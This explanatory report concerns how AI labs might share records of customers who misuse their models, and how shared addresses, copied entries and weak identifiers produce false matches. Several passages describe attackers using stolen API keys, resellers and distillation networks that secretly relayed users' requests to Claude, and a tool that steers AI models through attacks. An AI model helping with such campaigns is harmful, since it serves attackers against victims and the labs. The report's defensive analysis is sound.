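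The newer IPv6 system has plenty of addresses, and only 5.6% of its traffic came from massively shared ones. However, Hsu and colleagues found that one large US provider sent 47% of its IPv6 traffic from shared addresses. Proxies create the same problem by design. For one proxy service aimed at businesses, more than 90% of the traffic came from massively shared addresses in every country where it was popular. An attacker may hide behind the same proxy that an ordinary company uses to reach the internet.

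Existing blocklists catch innocent users. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues examined 151 public lists in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020). About 60% of the lists contained at least one address that several people were using at once, and 53% contained at least one from a range that a provider reassigns daily. One shared address had 78 active users, and some reused addresses stayed listed for all 44 days of the study's longer observation period.

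Those are the worst cases, and for 68.5% of the shared addresses, the researchers found only two active users. But they could count only people running the file-sharing program BitTorrent, so the real numbers are higher. Of the 65 network operators they surveyed, 59% said they used blocklists to block addresses directly.

An experiment at Google is closer to what the labs are doing. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues pooled abuse reports from six Google services over two weeks in April 2015, which gave them 45 million IP addresses. 62% of them also carried legitimate traffic. Entries need an expiry date partly because two-thirds of the addresses were abusive for only one day, since a typical device went through about 20 addresses in the two weeks.

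The pooled addresses were still useful. An average service could have blocked 14% of its abusive traffic using reports from the others, even though the services dealt with different kinds of abuse. Thomas and colleagues concluded that blocking on an address alone would shut out too many innocent users, and suggested feeding addresses into systems that also weigh other evidence. That approach seems right for AI labs too.

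A server's address is often more specific than a user's. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared five blocklists with records of which websites are hosted at which address. Almost half of the listed addresses hosted a single domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. An address an attacker rents for one server can therefore be a fairly good identifier, but the contributor has to check what else is hosted there.

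### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a string of bits, and two versions of the same picture produce strings that differ in only a few places. The distance between two hashes is the number of places where they differ. Whoever runs the comparison sets a threshold and treats any pair at or below it as a match. If the threshold is too low, cropped or recoloured copies are missed, and if it is too high, harmless pictures match.

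A small increase in the matching threshold can produce many more false matches, even if every entry on the list is correct. If a list holds a million 64-bit hashes, and unrelated pictures produce random hashes, then a threshold of 6 differing bits would match about one harmless upload in 220,000. A threshold of 10 would match about one in 100 against the same list.

The number of false matches also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. A longer hash makes it easier to distinguish copies of an image from unrelated images. But real images don't vary randomly. Screenshots of the same form look alike, as do portraits on a white background, so an operator has to measure the error rate on ordinary uploads. The entry should state which hashing method the contributor used and the threshold at which it tested the hash. A recipient that loosens the threshold to catch more copies is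 then responsible for the extra false matches.

The labs may also want to match text that is similar but not identical, such as the standing instructions an attacker gives a model. Even a correct match can point to the wrong user. Anthropic found unrelated groups using PentAGI and variants of it. PentAGI is a program that directs AI models through the steps of an attack, and anyone can download it, including a company testing its own defences. A lab that matches a fingerprint of the program's instructions can identify the program but learns very little about who is running it.

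### Who is behind an AI account

The account holder, the payer and the person typing on an AI service are usually the same person or company, but they differed in several of the cases Anthropic described in September 2026.

Stolen access keys are the simplest example. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one customer's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and related organisations using only stolen keys, and mixed the malicious requests with the owners' ordinary ones. In both cases, the attacker was the person using the key, while the account holder and the payer were victims.

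Other labs may still need to hear about such a customer. In another case, a Russian-speaking group broke into an AI vendor's test environment and took its keys for several AI providers. A lab that discovers such a theft should warn the others, because the thief may be using the keys to their services too. But the entry must state the customer's role. A recipient that sees "victim of key theft" should call the customer and replace the key, whereas it might close the account if the entry said "attacker".

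Resellers further separate the account holder, the payer and the person typing. They sell access to AI models through accounts they control, often to people in countries where the labs do not offer their services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant for copying Claude with requests from unrelated customers. The holder of such an account may be an invented person, the payer may be someone whose card was stolen, and the person typing could be any of the reseller's customers.

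Attributing a pool of accounts to one company may be only partly right. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies that develop AI models. If a lab lists each of those accounts as "Alibaba", the label fits the campaign as a whole, but a recipient that finds the same payment card on its own service cannot tell which company's requests it is seeing.

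Some people have sent requests to Claude without knowing it. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed the answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek similarly relayed requests from some users of its own models. One affected user, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, entered internal code and working passwords into what looked like Kimi. The engineer had no account with Anthropic, had paid it nothing and could not have known where the text went.

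Xiaomi reran its users' conversations with its own models through Claude, and these contained the names and email addresses of hundreds of people. An investigator who finds an email address in such a conversation could easily take it for the attacker's, when it belongs to someone who had asked Xiaomi's assistant for help. The same mistake is possible whenever users paste in documents. A victim of a break-in may also paste the attacker's domain into a chat to ask what it is. Contributors and recipients should keep identifiers from an account's registration, payment and connection records separate from those that appear only in its conversations.

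Anthropic made these attributions itself and has published little of the evidence behind them. It also competes with the companies it names. The routes the requests took matter more here than the companies' motives, and each route would mislead a lab that assumes one account means one user.

### How many matches are right

Even when the contributor has named the right party, most matches can be false. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which are malicious. The shared list contains only correct entries, and it matches 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the others.

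That gives 900 true matches and about 10,000 false ones, so only 8% of the matches are correct. The cause is the same as for the misuse classifier in the previous section.

Now suppose each entry also contains a second identifier, and a recipient counts a match only if both identifiers match. The second identifier is weaker than the first and independent of it, matching 80% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. Requiring both leaves 720 of the 900 true matches and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so about 88% of the remaining matches are correct.

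With this improvement, the lab misses 280 of the 1,000 malicious accounts, up from 100. The tradeoff is worthwhile if somebody may lose their account because of a match.

The calculation also depends on the word "independent". Let the first identifier be the address of a proxy, and let the second be a set of technical details that the proxy adds to every connection. Across the whole service, only 1% of innocent accounts have those details, so the second identifier looks useful. But nearly everyone who comes through the proxy has them. What matters is how many innocent accounts match the second identifier after they have already matched the first:

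| Innocent accounts that match the second identifier, among those that matched the first | False matches left | True matches left | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 720 | 88% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 720 | 42% |
| 90% (same proxy) | 9,000 | 720 | 7% |

In the last row, the lab does slightly worse with two identifiers than with one, because the second removes some of the malicious accounts from the matches and almost none of the innocent ones. Even a modest connection between the two identifiers, as in the middle row, cuts the share of correct matches by more than half.

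A lab that receives two identifiers can measure how well the second rules out innocent users who match the first. It can sample accounts that matched the first identifier and that its investigators have cleared, then count how many also match the second. Until it has that figure, it can ask whether a single ordinary cause, such as a proxy, a shared office or a stolen key, could give an innocent user both identifiers.

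The stolen-key example fails this test. Both of the firm's identifiers matched at Lab B, but Lab A had copied them from the same account record. The matches showed that the two labs had the same customer, but not who had typed the malicious requests.

Suppose Lab A had instead shared one combined entry that marked the billing identifier as a theft victim's and the proxy's address as the attacker's. The firm's own requests to Lab B do not come through the proxy, so they would not match. The student at Lab C uses the proxy but has a different billing identifier, so the student would not match either. If the thief had also stolen the firm's key for Lab B and used it through the same proxy, both identifiers would match, and Lab B would have good reason to call the firm and replace its key.

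### Which identifiers labs may share alone

The table ranks identifiers by how well they single out a user or an item and how long they stay valid. The ranking is a judgment and may not hold in every case.

| Identifier | What it singles out | How long it stays valid | May a lab share it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash of a malicious file | One file, whoever has it | Indefinitely | Yes |
| Domain under the attacker's control | Usually one operator | Until the registration lapses or changes hands | Yes, with evidence of control |
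| Perceptual hash | One picture and others that look like it | Indefinitely | Yes, with method and threshold |
| Identity document | One person, who may be a victim | Years | No |
| Payment card | One card, which may be stolen or shared by staff | Until the bank replaces it | No |
| Email address or phone number | One mailbox or line | Minutes to years | No |
| Address of a rented server | Often one operator, sometimes many websites | Until the rental ends | No |
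| Company email domain | Everybody at the company | Years | No |
| Home, mobile or proxy address | Anything from one household to thousands of users | Often a day | No |
| Name | Everybody who has it or chooses to use it | A lifetime, if it is real | No |

A hash may go on the list on its own because it identifies a file, which a recipient can often examine for itself. A domain qualifies only if the contributor can show that the attacker runs it. Registration records or requests in which the user configures the server might show this. A match on either a hash or a domain doesn't prove that a user is malicious, since security researchers also collect dangerous files and write about attackers' domains.

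Identity documents rank low on the list because a criminal can get an account that someone else verified with a real document. They rank there even though they last for years and identify one person better than anything else on the list. The group that stole keys from the AI vendor also had victims complete a genuine identity check for another online service while it captured the verified session. If labs rely more on identity checks, criminals will have more reason to use this scheme against them. An entry based on a document alone would then do lasting damage to the document's owner.

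Payment cards have a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that fraudulent accounts often use stolen cards or virtual ones, which are easy to replace. A card that appears on several banned accounts is good evidence that the accounts are connected, but it doesn't show that the cardholder controls them.

Contributors should list an identifier marked "No" in the table only alongside another that passes the test of independence. Before sharing any identifiers, they should also count how many of their own accounts have each one. If 400 customers have used an address and one of them was malicious, the address does not belong on the list. A low count is less conclusive, because an address used by a single customer at one lab may have thousands of users elsewhere.

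Outside data can fill part of that gap. Ramanathan and colleagues published the reused addresses they found, and Hsu and colleagues mention a technical proposal from May 2026 that would let internet providers report which of their addresses are shared. It is unclear how many providers will adopt it. Until they do, a lab should assume that an address on a home, mobile or proxy network has other users.

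These rules will keep some useful information off the list. When an attacker frequently changes cards, email addresses and proxies, contributors will not have two independent identifiers that last long enough to share. A lab can still describe the attacker's technique, without naming a customer, so that other labs can look for it among their own users.

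## Recording where an entry came from

A fourth lab will probably trust an entry more if three labs have listed the same customer than if only one has. The extra trust is justified only if the three labs found the misuse independently. Organisations that use older lists have often copied findings from one another without saying so, and others then mistook the copies for independent confirmation.

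### The Kaspersky test

Around the start of 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky tested whether its competitors were copying its verdicts. It wrote 20 harmless programs and set its own product to report ten of them as malicious. It then uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many companies' antivirus products and displays the results. Ten days later, according to Kaspersky, up to 14 other companies were also flagging the falsely labelled files.

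WeLiveSecurity (2010), the blog of a competitor that had not flagged the files, described the result as less damning than it sounded. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Another had called them "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner, which the blog said might be defensible as a short-term warning. Borrowing a competitor's warning for a few days can be reasonable, because customers would otherwise be unprotected until the company's own analysts had checked the file. But once the warning appears on VirusTotal under the borrower's name, nobody else can tell that the borrower didn't reach that conclusion itself.

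Other companies had similar experiences. In March 2010, Panda Security published a harmless file that its servers were set to report as malicious, so that customers could test their connection to those servers. It later cited the file as evidence that copying was an industry-wide problem that affected even Kaspersky. In 2012, the Russian company Dr.Web sent out two clean files with a note saying so. Boris Sharov of Dr.Web recalled in MalwareTips' *Antivirus Makers Are Really Just a Herd of Sheep, Dr.Web Experiment Shows* that almost half of the antivirus products on the market were flagging the files within a week.

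In August 2015, former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had secretly tricked competitors' products into flagging harmless files. They said that Kaspersky had assigned a team to this and that the campaign ran for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013, according to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky accused of sabotage to harm competitors*. Kaspersky denied it and said that it had been a victim of such an attack itself in November 2012. Someone, still unidentified, did alter legitimate files and submit them to VirusTotal in 2012 and 2013, and several products, including Kaspersky's, began to flag the originals, as ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* recounts.

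The Reuters story, which Lincoln Daily News reprinted, also explains why the companies were so easy to fool. They licensed each other's detection software, exchanged samples and sent suspicious files to VirusTotal. This sharing helped them identify new viruses faster, but it also let them rely on each other's work instead of finding malicious files themselves.

### Copying between security companies today

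Many antivirus verdicts still have a common origin. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of labelled malware for researchers, found that 11 products used BitDefender's detection engine to varying degrees. If all 11 flag a file, their verdicts may all come from that one engine. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that works out a malware family's name from many products' verdicts, gives related products a single vote when they produce the same label.

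That correction works only for documented relationships. To find the others, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, wrote harmless programs that imitated a keylogger (malware that records what a person types) and submitted one to each of 30 security companies. Whenever somebody ran a program, it contacted a web address that the researchers controlled, and that address encoded the program's history. The program also left behind a new copy of itself that carried this history, so if another company ran the copy, the researchers could see which machine had run its parent.

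The companies analysed 20 of the 30 programs, but only 17% of the companies shared what they extracted. A few central platforms redistributed much of the information. In one case, a platform passed a file to an unidentified organisation in Germany, which ran it and sent the resulting copy back, so the platform received its own finding as somebody else's submission. Galloway and colleagues warn that resharing can create an "illusion of consensus".

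Uploading the files also put one of the researchers' own web domains on a blocklist, although the domain had only recorded visits. The registrar suspended the domain about ten days after the upload, citing the blocklist.

An average of 27.5 security companies called the imitation keylogger malicious, but this doesn't prove they copied each other, because the researchers had designed it to look suspicious. The researchers also compressed and encrypted WinRAR, an ordinary program for making files smaller, and uploaded the result. Between 31 and 40 of VirusTotal's 72 detectors flagged it, which Galloway and colleagues attributed to the unusual packaging. Companies can make the same mistake even when each examines the file itself, and that may have happened here.

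Other recent work suggests that wholesale copying is uncommon. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, analysed 13,308 public threat reports from two decades and found that overlap between companies was typically low. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier finding that two leading paid services overlapped by 2.5% to 4.0% on the attackers they tracked.

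But a low overlap between lists does not help a recipient judge an entry that appears on several of them. In June 2025, 665 domains were on all three of the blocklists compared in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025). Three teams may have discovered each domain independently, or one team may have discovered it and the other two copied it.

Outsiders usually cannot work out afterwards where an entry came from. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared collections of malicious "skills", add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. In one collection, 73% of the records had the same content as records in a larger collection, where the matching records made up 15% of the total. The researchers declined to infer who had copied from whom. Contributors therefore have to record the origin when they make the entry.

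### How copies distort the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much difference copying makes. Suppose one in 100 of the customers a lab looks into is malicious, so the odds are 1 to 99. One lab then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely to turn up if a customer is malicious as if the customer is innocent. The odds of malice become 20 to 99, or a 17% chance.

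A second independent finding of the same strength multiplies the odds by 20 again, raising them to 400 to 99, or an 80% chance. A third raises them to 8,000 to 99, or 99%. But if the second and third labs only copied the first, they would have listed the customer whether or not the customer was malicious, so their entries leave the chance at 17%. A recipient that mistakes the copies for independent findings would expect about one in 100 such customers to be innocent, when about 83 would be.

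Some labs will copy entries and others will investigate. Suppose an investigation catches 80% of malicious customers and wrongly accuses 4% of innocent ones, which gives the same factor of 20. After the first lab makes its entry, each of two other labs either copies it or investigates for itself. The table shows how likely a customer is to be malicious once all three labs have listed them.

| Chance that each later lab merely copies | Chance that the customer is malicious |
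|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 100% | 17% |

Even a little copying makes entries much less reliable. If labs copy one time in ten instead of investigating, the share of innocent customers among those with three entries rises from about 1% to 12%. Each lab would wrongly confirm almost 14% of innocent customers, compared with 4% if it always investigated.

Labs can end up in this position even if all of them reason carefully. Two economics papers from 1992 explain why: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In the second paper's model, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence they had. Once the early decisions lean far enough one way, a rational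 person follows them even if their own evidence points the other way. This starts a cascade, in which further decisions add no information. The paper proves that a cascade is almost certain to begin if enough people decide in turn, and that it can settle on the wrong answer.

In a simple model of a cascade, both answers start out equally likely, each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, and anyone facing a tie follows their own evidence. About 16% of cascades are wrong, however many people join. If 101 people instead pooled their evidence and took the majority view, they would almost never be wrong. This is a reason for labs to share the type and strength of their evidence along with their verdict.

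Engineers who combine sensor readings have the same problem. If two sensors exchange estimates and each counts the other's as new information, both overstate their certainty. Julier and Uhlmann's *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (1997) introduced a way to combine estimates without overstating their certainty, however much information they share. When this method is used on a single quantity, a second estimate that is no more precise than the first adds no certainty. A lab that does not know how two entries are related can likewise count them as one.

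### Ibrahim and the FBI form

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled out a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. He wanted her on four watch lists: one for visa officers, one for extra screening at airports, and one each for Canada and Australia. He was supposed to tick the lists she should *not* be on, but he ticked the four he wanted instead. The government therefore put her on the two he had left blank, the no-fly list and a border-inspection database. A federal court in San Francisco described what followed in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014).

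On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then took her off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day. But she remained in the central terrorist database, which sends entries to other agencies' lists, and on the lists used by visa officers and for extra screening.

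The State Department's visa office then acted on her record without knowing the reason for it. On 3 January, an official there wrote that a stack of planned visa revocations, including Ibrahim's, contained "virtually no derogatory information". To learn the reason for each, the office would have had to contact each FBI agent individually, and in the official's experience agents called back slowly or not at all. The office decided that the existence of an investigation was enough and revoked Ibrahim's student visa on 31 January.

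A week later, a colleague in the same office told the US embassy in Malaysia that law enforcement was interested in Ibrahim "as a potential terrorist". In the same message, the colleague guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa. Ibrahim learned of the revocation in March, when she tried to fly back to the United States.

Over the next two years, officials took her off the extra-screening list, added her to the Canadian and Australian lists, removed her from the central database, put her back and removed her again. The trial record contains no reason for most of these changes. In 2009 officials added her to the database again, under a secret exception to their usual standard.

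Ibrahim had sued in January 2006, but Kelley discovered his mistake only in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. At the trial that December, the government conceded that she had never been a threat. By then the case had been to the appeals court twice and had taken $3.8 million worth of lawyers' time, according to LexisNexis' *DOJ Cries 'Terror' in Visa Lawsuit to Cover Up FBI Blunder* (2014). The Ninth Circuit later heard a dispute over who should pay for that time.

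The judge compared the false entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away". Correcting the central database would not automatically have corrected the copies, so the court ordered the agencies to search each of their databases for the mistake and certify under oath that they had removed or corrected it.

Kelley's mistake does not explain all of Ibrahim's difficulties. He intended to put her on four lists, so she might have lost her visa even if he had filled out the form correctly. The government also had different, classified grounds for refusing her a new visa in 2009, and the judge found them sufficient if accurate. But officials could hardly tell which effects came from the mistake and which from the other evidence, because the shared records did not give the reasons for the entries.

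Her daughter, a US citizen who was due to testify, had a similar problem on the first day of the trial, when she could not board her flight from Kuala Lumpur. She had matched a record whose category meant only that other agencies might hold damaging information relevant to whether she could enter the country. Citizens do not need permission to enter, and officials soon corrected the record.

### World-Check and the Finsbury Park Mosque

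Banks use World-Check, a commercial database, to check whether a customer could be a legal or financial risk. Thomson Reuters, which owned it, sold access to 49 of the world's 50 biggest banks, according to Middle East Eye's *London mosque launches legal case to be taken off terrorism database*. World-Check listed the Finsbury Park Mosque in London in its "Terrorism" category.

HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014, and several other banks then refused to take it as a customer. The mosque learned of the entry only in June 2015, from the BBC, and sued for libel in March 2016. Thomson Reuters apologised in court in February 2017, and Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017) reproduces the statement in full.

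The entry was based on press reports and allegations from many years earlier. The mosque had since reorganised, and the charity that ran it had not existed at the time. Thomson Reuters paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017). IBTimes UK (2017) reported that another 25 to 30 people and organisations had told the mosque's lawyers they believed they were listed too.

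HSBC did not say why it closed the account, and the mosque could only infer that World-Check was responsible. If the mosque was right, a bank considering it as a customer in 2015 would have found a terrorism label, a closed account and refusals elsewhere, all based on the same old press reports. An entry that began with "newspaper allegations, before 2010" would have been much easier to judge.

### The Vermont false alarm

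On 29 December 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a list of indicators from Grizzly Steppe, their name for a Russian hacking campaign. Officials had shared the information with executives from 16 sectors, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Utility Cyber Attack that Wasn’t, for Now* (2017). Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, loaded the list into its scanner that night.

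The next morning an employee checked a Yahoo email account, and the scanner detected a connection to a listed address. The utility isolated the laptop and told the government. By 8 p.m. the *Washington Post* was reporting that Russian hackers had penetrated a Vermont utility. The address belonged to Yahoo, as the utility's general manager explained in Threatpost's *What Hack?*, and the laptop was not connected to the electricity grid. Officials told the company that other computers around the country had been contacting the same address, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*.

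Burlington Electric was right to treat the match as a lead, because the government had told recipients that the indicators might or might not mean malicious activity, Archer News reported. The newspaper nevertheless reported a Russian attack. Fortune (2017) could not establish whether officials had passed on wrong information, reporters had made false assumptions, or both.

The list gave little help to the people who handled the match. A security consultant told Archer News it was like a description of a man of average height in a blue hoodie. If the entry had identified the address as a Yahoo mail server and explained how the hackers had used it, the utility could probably have dismissed the match within minutes. Training material from SANS, a security institute, uses the case to teach that indicators are tools for investigation and do not identify an attacker.

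### The September 2026 advisory on model copying

In September 2026 a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic accused three of them in its own report that month, so a lab that reads both documents may think it has two sources.

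A reader cannot tell whether it does. The agencies list the models each company copied and the abilities it was after, but give no source or confidence level for any of these findings. The account of DeepSeek has a footnote, but it only cites DeepSeek's own technical report for the cost of training a model.

DeepSeek allegedly copied models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. None of those companies could have seen all of that in its own logs, so the agencies must have combined several companies' reports or had other sources. The agencies also describe how Chinese companies buy subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They could have learned this from intelligence work, or a lab could have inferred it from patterns of use.

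A date and a source for each finding would also help readers deal with apparent errors. According to the advisory, the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same Google model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* then reported that Moonshot had copied 18 models, a total that counts this one twice.

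Information also flows from the government to the labs. The White House made a similar accusation in April, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to ASIS International, the memo also announced plans to give US AI companies information about copying campaigns. A lab's finding could therefore reach the government and return to the lab as apparent confirmation, as the test file returned to the platform that sent it out.

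Labs should not count the advisory as an additional independent origin until the agencies identify which findings they made themselves. Labs may still have good reason to act on it, since the agencies may have checked the companies' evidence, and a lab can use the techniques described in the advisory to search its own logs.

### What the record should contain

Security companies already have a common format, STIX, for exchanging this kind of information. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) describes a STIX report as a graph that links objects such as threat actors, malware and indicators. The standards body OASIS published the current version, STIX 2.1, in 2021. It covers much of what AI labs would need to record, but a contributor may leave most of it out.

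| What labs should record | What STIX 2.1 offers | What labs would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| First observer | `created_by_ref`, the organisation that created the object | The creator may have copied the finding, so name the first observer separately |
| Type of evidence | A "based-on" link from an indicator to the observed data | A required choice: own logs, payment records, outside tip or public report |
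| Date of the misuse | An optional observed-data object, which must give `first_observed` and `last_observed` | Require the object with every entry, since an indicator's `created` field gives only the date somebody wrote the indicator |
| Confidence | `confidence`, from 0 to 100 | Separate figures for the misuse and for who did it |
| Earlier entry it relies on | A "derived-from" link | Make the link required |
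| Chain of recipients | No standard field | A list of everyone who passed the entry on, with dates |

STIX also has tables that convert verbal confidence scales into numbers. On the simplest scale, "low" covers 1 to 29, "medium" 30 to 69 and "high" 70 to 100. A label like "high" is too broad to be much use in decisions about a customer, so labs should give the number and check it against results. About nine in ten of the entries that a contributor rates at 90 should prove correct.

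Another scale comes from military intelligence. Its top grade means "confirmed by other sources", and STIX converts it to 90. A recipient that treats the other sources' entries as further support for that 90 counts the same evidence twice. A contributor's confidence figure should therefore reflect only its own evidence.

Two confidence figures are better than one because independent findings may confirm only part of an entry. In the stolen-key example, suppose the thief also had the firm's key for Lab B and used it for more attacks. Labs A and B would each discover break-ins under the firm's name. Together, these independent origins make it nearly certain that the attacks took place. But neither lab has evidence that the firm was responsible, and both would be wrong to blame it.

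To keep copies from counting as confirmation, the labs could adopt these rules:

1. The first observer gives each finding a random origin number, and every copy keeps that number.
2. A lab that lists a customer after seeing another lab's entry includes the earlier origin number, even if it has since found evidence of its own.
3. The lab's finding gets a new origin number only if a reviewer who has not seen the earlier entry would list the customer on the lab's own evidence.
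4. A match never gets a new origin number. It tells other labs where the customer has an account, but adds no evidence of misuse.
5. Recipients count origin numbers, not entries. All entries without a number count together as one origin at most.

The third rule is necessary because many genuine findings will begin with a tip. A lab that hears about a customer from a competitor and then finds break-in commands in its own logs has real evidence that the other labs should know about. But the tip may have influenced how the investigator read those logs, so this review has to be blind, like the one before any entry is shared.

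A dishonest or careless contributor could still give a copied entry a new number. The labs can catch some of this by occasionally asking a contributor to show its evidence to an auditor. Few entries will have more than one origin, especially if the misuse that different labs see overlaps as little as the attackers that different threat-intelligence companies see. Recipients will therefore have to treat many entries as leads, which is reasonable when one finding as strong as the earlier example leaves an 83% chance that the customer is innocent.

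### Protecting secret sources

Contributors sometimes cannot reveal how they know something. Doing so could put an informant at risk, expose a tip that a government agency shared in confidence, or show attackers how to avoid detection. The US watch-list system handles this by keeping the central list, which Ibrahim was on, unclassified and storing the classified evidence behind its entries in a separate database that fewer people can see.

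AI labs could separate the two in the same way. Recipients would see the type of evidence, the week of the misuse and the confidence figures, and the contributor would keep the logs and the name of the source. But the visa office's experience shows that this works only if recipients can reach somebody who knows the evidence. Each entry should name a contact who must answer within two working days. The contact need not reveal the source, but should be able to say whether the suspicion still stands and whether the contributor saw the misuse first-hand. If nobody answers, recipients should stop relying on the entry.

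A secret source can also create false agreement. If an agency tips off two labs about a customer and each lab's entry gives the origin only as "an outside tip", a third lab will think the entries have two separate origins. To prevent this, the agency can give both labs the same random number with the tip, and the labs can use it as the origin number. Recipients will then see that the two entries have the same source without learning what it is.

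An informant who contacts two labs separately may not cooperate with such a scheme. The labs could ask a neutral office, perhaps at the Frontier Model Forum, to compare their confidential sources and assign the numbers. Attackers would want to steal that office's list of informants, so the labs should use the office only for entries that rest mainly on a person's word. If they think even that is too dangerous, they can treat all entries from undisclosed informants as having one origin. This would keep them from counting one person's accusation as several, though they would sometimes miss real confirmation.

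## Deciding who may add entries

The rules described so far work only if contributors follow them, and a recipient can rarely tell from an entry whether its contributor did. Whoever runs a list therefore has to decide whose entries to accept. The Frontier Model Forum seems to decide by membership, since its sharing agreement covers the member firms. It will need a better criterion if it goes ahead with its plans to exchange information with other AI companies and governments.

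The European Union's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has an admission procedure for a similar purpose. Regulators accredit organisations that are good at finding illegal content as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must handle their reports before other people's. A trusted flagger reports posts, pages or products to one platform at a time and doesn't add entries to a shared list. But the EU had to decide how an organisation earns trust and how it can lose it, and the labs will have to do the same.

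### How Article 22 works

An organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that oversees the Digital Services Act (DSA) in its country. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* summarises the three tests in Article 22 of the Act. The applicant must have particular expertise in detecting illegal content, be independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. Status granted in one country is valid throughout the EU.

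Regulators seem to judge expertise mostly by past work. In *What can we learn from “trusted flaggers” decisions?*, the law firm BDK Advokati's review of decisions granting trusted flagger status, every applicant but one had already sent platforms numerous notices. The exception, the Italian children's charity Telefono Azzurro, had regularly passed sensitive content to a police body instead.

Regulators do not admit every applicant. RTR's *Bescheid*, a formal Austrian decision, rejects a company that wanted to report online fraud. The German government told the Bundestag that it had received 27 applications, but heise online's *Digital Services Act* counts only four German flaggers. Some applicants may still be waiting. Regulators can also set conditions. When the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), Germany's regulator, admitted an association of online traders, it required the association to report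 changes in its leadership. This seems sensible, because a change of people can affect an organisation's accuracy.

A platform must prioritize a flagger's notices only within the flagger's designated area. The Central Bank of Ireland is a designated flagger for scams and fraud, so if it reported a racist post, the notice would get no priority. Priority only speeds up the decision. The platform still decides whether the content is illegal, and the Dutch regulator ACM reminds applicants that a platform does not necessarily have to remove what they report.

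Each flagger must publish a report on its notices at least once a year, but it doesn't have to count its mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust in the Digital Service Act's Trusted Flaggers* says the report must include at least the number of notices by platform, by type of content and by the action the platform took.

Under Article 22, a platform with information that a flagger has submitted a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices must send it to the regulator that granted the flagger's status. Some of this information can come from users' complaints. If the regulator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the status during the investigation. The flagger therefore loses its priority before anyone has proved that it did poor work, but this is a mild penalty because it can still send notices like any other user. The regulator revokes the status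 if the flagger no longer meets the conditions for it, but must first let the flagger respond.

No regulator appears to have publicly suspended or revoked a flagger's status by early December 2026. The flaggers may all be careful, or platforms may not be reporting the careless ones. Outsiders could also miss a suspension, because the Commission's public list has columns for each flagger's area and date of admission but none for changes of status. BVDW (2026), the German digital industry's association, complained that the Commission doesn't have to tell platforms about suspensions or revocations.

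### The study and draft guidelines of May 2026

Platforms had their own trusted informants long before the DSA. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026), published on 29 May, covers the new system and its voluntary predecessors. It identified 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, 12 by civil society groups and four by governmental organisations. According to Radel-Cormann's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026), the operators often chose members by reputation. The labs will be tempted to do the same, since many of their investigators know each other. Judging people by reputation takes little effort and is often right, but it gives a newcomer no way to qualify and the other members no occasion to drop an old colleague whose work has got worse.

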